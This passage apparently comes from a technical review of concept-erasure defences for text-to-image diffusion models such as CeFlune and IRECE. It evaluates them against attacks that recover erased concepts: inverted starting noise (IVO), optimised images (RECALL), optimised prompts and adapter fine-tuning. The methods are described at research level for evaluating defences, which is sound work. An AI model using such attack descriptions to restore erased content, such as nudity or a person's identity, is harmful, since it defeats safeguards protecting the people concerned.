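The effect on general image quality varied. After nudity erasure, FID improved for ESD and Receler but worsened from 18.5 to 19.0 for ACE and from 16.7 to 17.8 for EAP. Training takes longer despite using fewer steps, because each round of generating 20 images takes about 44 seconds. ACE's training time rose from 4 hours 40 minutes to 7 hours 20 minutes. UCE can't use the method because it has no training loop.

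Adaptive sampling targets ordinary seeds, which matter most to ordinary users. There is little reason to expect it to protect against starting noise computed from a photograph. Random draws will almost never resemble such noise, so training will almost never include it.

### Editing a few selected layers

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* presents the IVO attack on starting noise along with a defence, CeFlune. CeFlune looks for the layers that respond to the concept, then retrains only those. The idea comes from brain imaging, where researchers compare activity during a task with activity at rest.

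CeFlune runs the original model with a prompt such as "church" and again with an empty prompt, recording how strongly each linear layer responds at every sampling step and averaging the records over 60 seeds. If a layer's two records rise and fall together, the word has little effect on that layer. CeFlune therefore selects the layers whose records show no significant correlation. For parachutes, it selected 6 of the model's 264 linear layers, and those 6 contain about 1% of the model's weights.

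The choice of layers seems to matter. Retraining random layers with about the same number of weights suppressed the concept in 74.5% of images from plain prompts, compared with 96.8% for CeFlune. IVO succeeded in 85.4% of attempts against the models with random layers retrained, compared with 43.5% against CeFlune. However, the selection needs many seeds to become stable. The layers chosen with 20 seeds had an average overlap of only 45% with those chosen with 60.

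CeFlune's losses all concern the model's behaviour when the prompt names the concept. The main loss moves the model's prediction for such a prompt towards ESD's target. CeFlune sets the strength to one less than the model's default guidance scale, so a scale of 7.5 gives a strength of 6.5. A second loss penalises any part of the prediction that still points towards the concept, and removing this loss raised IVO's success rate to 95.6%. A third preserves the parts of the prediction unrelated to the concept. The last makes the selected layers respond to the concept's name, such as "church", as they originally responded to no prompt.

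None of these terms sets a target for the new model's empty-prompt prediction, and the training images are unrelated to the concept. IVO keeps the concept's name in the prompt, so it tests the prediction that CeFlune trains. The study doesn't include text-free inversion, which would be a harder test.

IVO's attack success rate is 43.5% against CeFlune, compared with 59.6% against STEREO and 57.5% against AdvUnlearn. Repeated tries could account for much of the 43.5%, because the formula for repeated draws gives an upper limit of about 35% for 30 ordinary seeds. CeFlune's advantage is smaller under RECALL, another team's optimised-image attack, which succeeds 45.0% of the time against CeFlune and 50.2% against STEREO. Against optimised prompts, CeFlune does slightly worse than STEREO. The same team designed both IVO and CeFlune, and it didn't adapt IVO to the defence.

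CeFlune's effect on unrelated images varies with the erased concept. It was tested on 200 unrelated captions, using CLIP scores to measure how well the images matched them. For five of the six erased concepts, the average score was 25.6, close to the original model's 25.8. For parachutes, it was only 19.6, so CeFlune's perfect score on parachutes came from a model that had become worse at generating images in general. Erasing Van Gogh's style with CeFlune lowered the score for prompts naming other painters from 31.5 to 24.9, while ESD lowered it to 29.1.

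Van Gogh's style also came back quickly with fine-tuning. The researchers trained a small adapter for 100 steps, one picture at a time. The model erased with CeFlune avoided the style in 99% of images before this training and in none afterward. The model erased with AdvUnlearn still avoided it in 72.5% afterward. An adapter can teach a model a style as well as revive one, so the test doesn't prove that the style survived erasure, but it also gives no evidence that CeFlune's edit is hard to undo.

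The erasure also works on newer models, suppressing concepts in 96.8% of images on Stable Diffusion 3 and 93.2% on FLUX, but the attacks were all run on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Replacing part of the latent during generation

IRECE leaves the erased model's weights alone and interrupts its sampling. Weng and colleagues designed it for the case where a tester starts from a traced noise. At a chosen step, IRECE shows the half-finished latent to the original, unerased model together with the concept's name. The cross-attention maps show which parts of the picture that model associates with the name. IRECE adds the maps together, marks every position above a threshold and replaces those positions with random noise:

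$$z_t^{*}=(1-M)\odot z_t+M\odot\xi,$$

where M is 1 at the marked positions and 0 elsewhere, and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. The erased model then finishes the picture.

Replacing the noise in the marked region with fresh noise destroys whatever the tester had encoded there, which should stop simple copying. But it also gives the erased model a task much like inpainting. If the marked region was a church tower, the model must fill it in using the surrounding roof and churchyard as context, and it may draw the tower again if it can still generate churches.

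The timing is also a compromise. Early in sampling, the object's location may not be clear enough in the latent. Later, pure noise is too strong for the denoiser at that step. Halfway through the schedule, for instance, the noise should have a strength of 0.85, but the replacement has a strength of 1.

Weng and colleagues report that IRECE reduces the reproduction rate by up to 40% in their white-box inversion test with an empty prompt. The rates were above 90% without IRECE, so many attempts still succeed. The benchmark and the defence come from the same study, and the ten concepts tested are all animals or vehicles, which occupy a definite region of the image. A painter's style covers the whole image, so IRECE might have to replace nearly all of it.

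Like other inference-time methods, IRECE only makes sense for a hosted service, because anyone who runs the model themselves can switch it off. Running IRECE also requires a copy of the unerased model, which they could use to generate the concept directly. The service must know which concepts to look for and run the original model for each one.

### What this does to ordinary editing

Many editing tools begin by tracing the user's picture back to noise. If a model can no longer regenerate churches from traced noise, it also can't brighten a wedding photograph taken in front of a church without changing the building. If a developer erases someone's identity, that person can't use the model to edit their own portrait. A developer may accept or even want this limitation, which text-based erasure mostly avoids.

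Erasure should not degrade pictures that don't contain the erased concept. ACE's results for other characters are encouraging on this point. The usual measure, FID on images generated from captions, can't show whether VisualErase or CeFlune meets this requirement, because it doesn't involve editing an input picture. A better test would trace ordinary photographs back to noise, regenerate them with the model before and after erasure, and compare the reconstructions. The photographs should include subjects that look similar to the erased concept, such as castles and town halls when the erased concept is churches, since a defence that detects its target by appearance is most likely to make errors on them.
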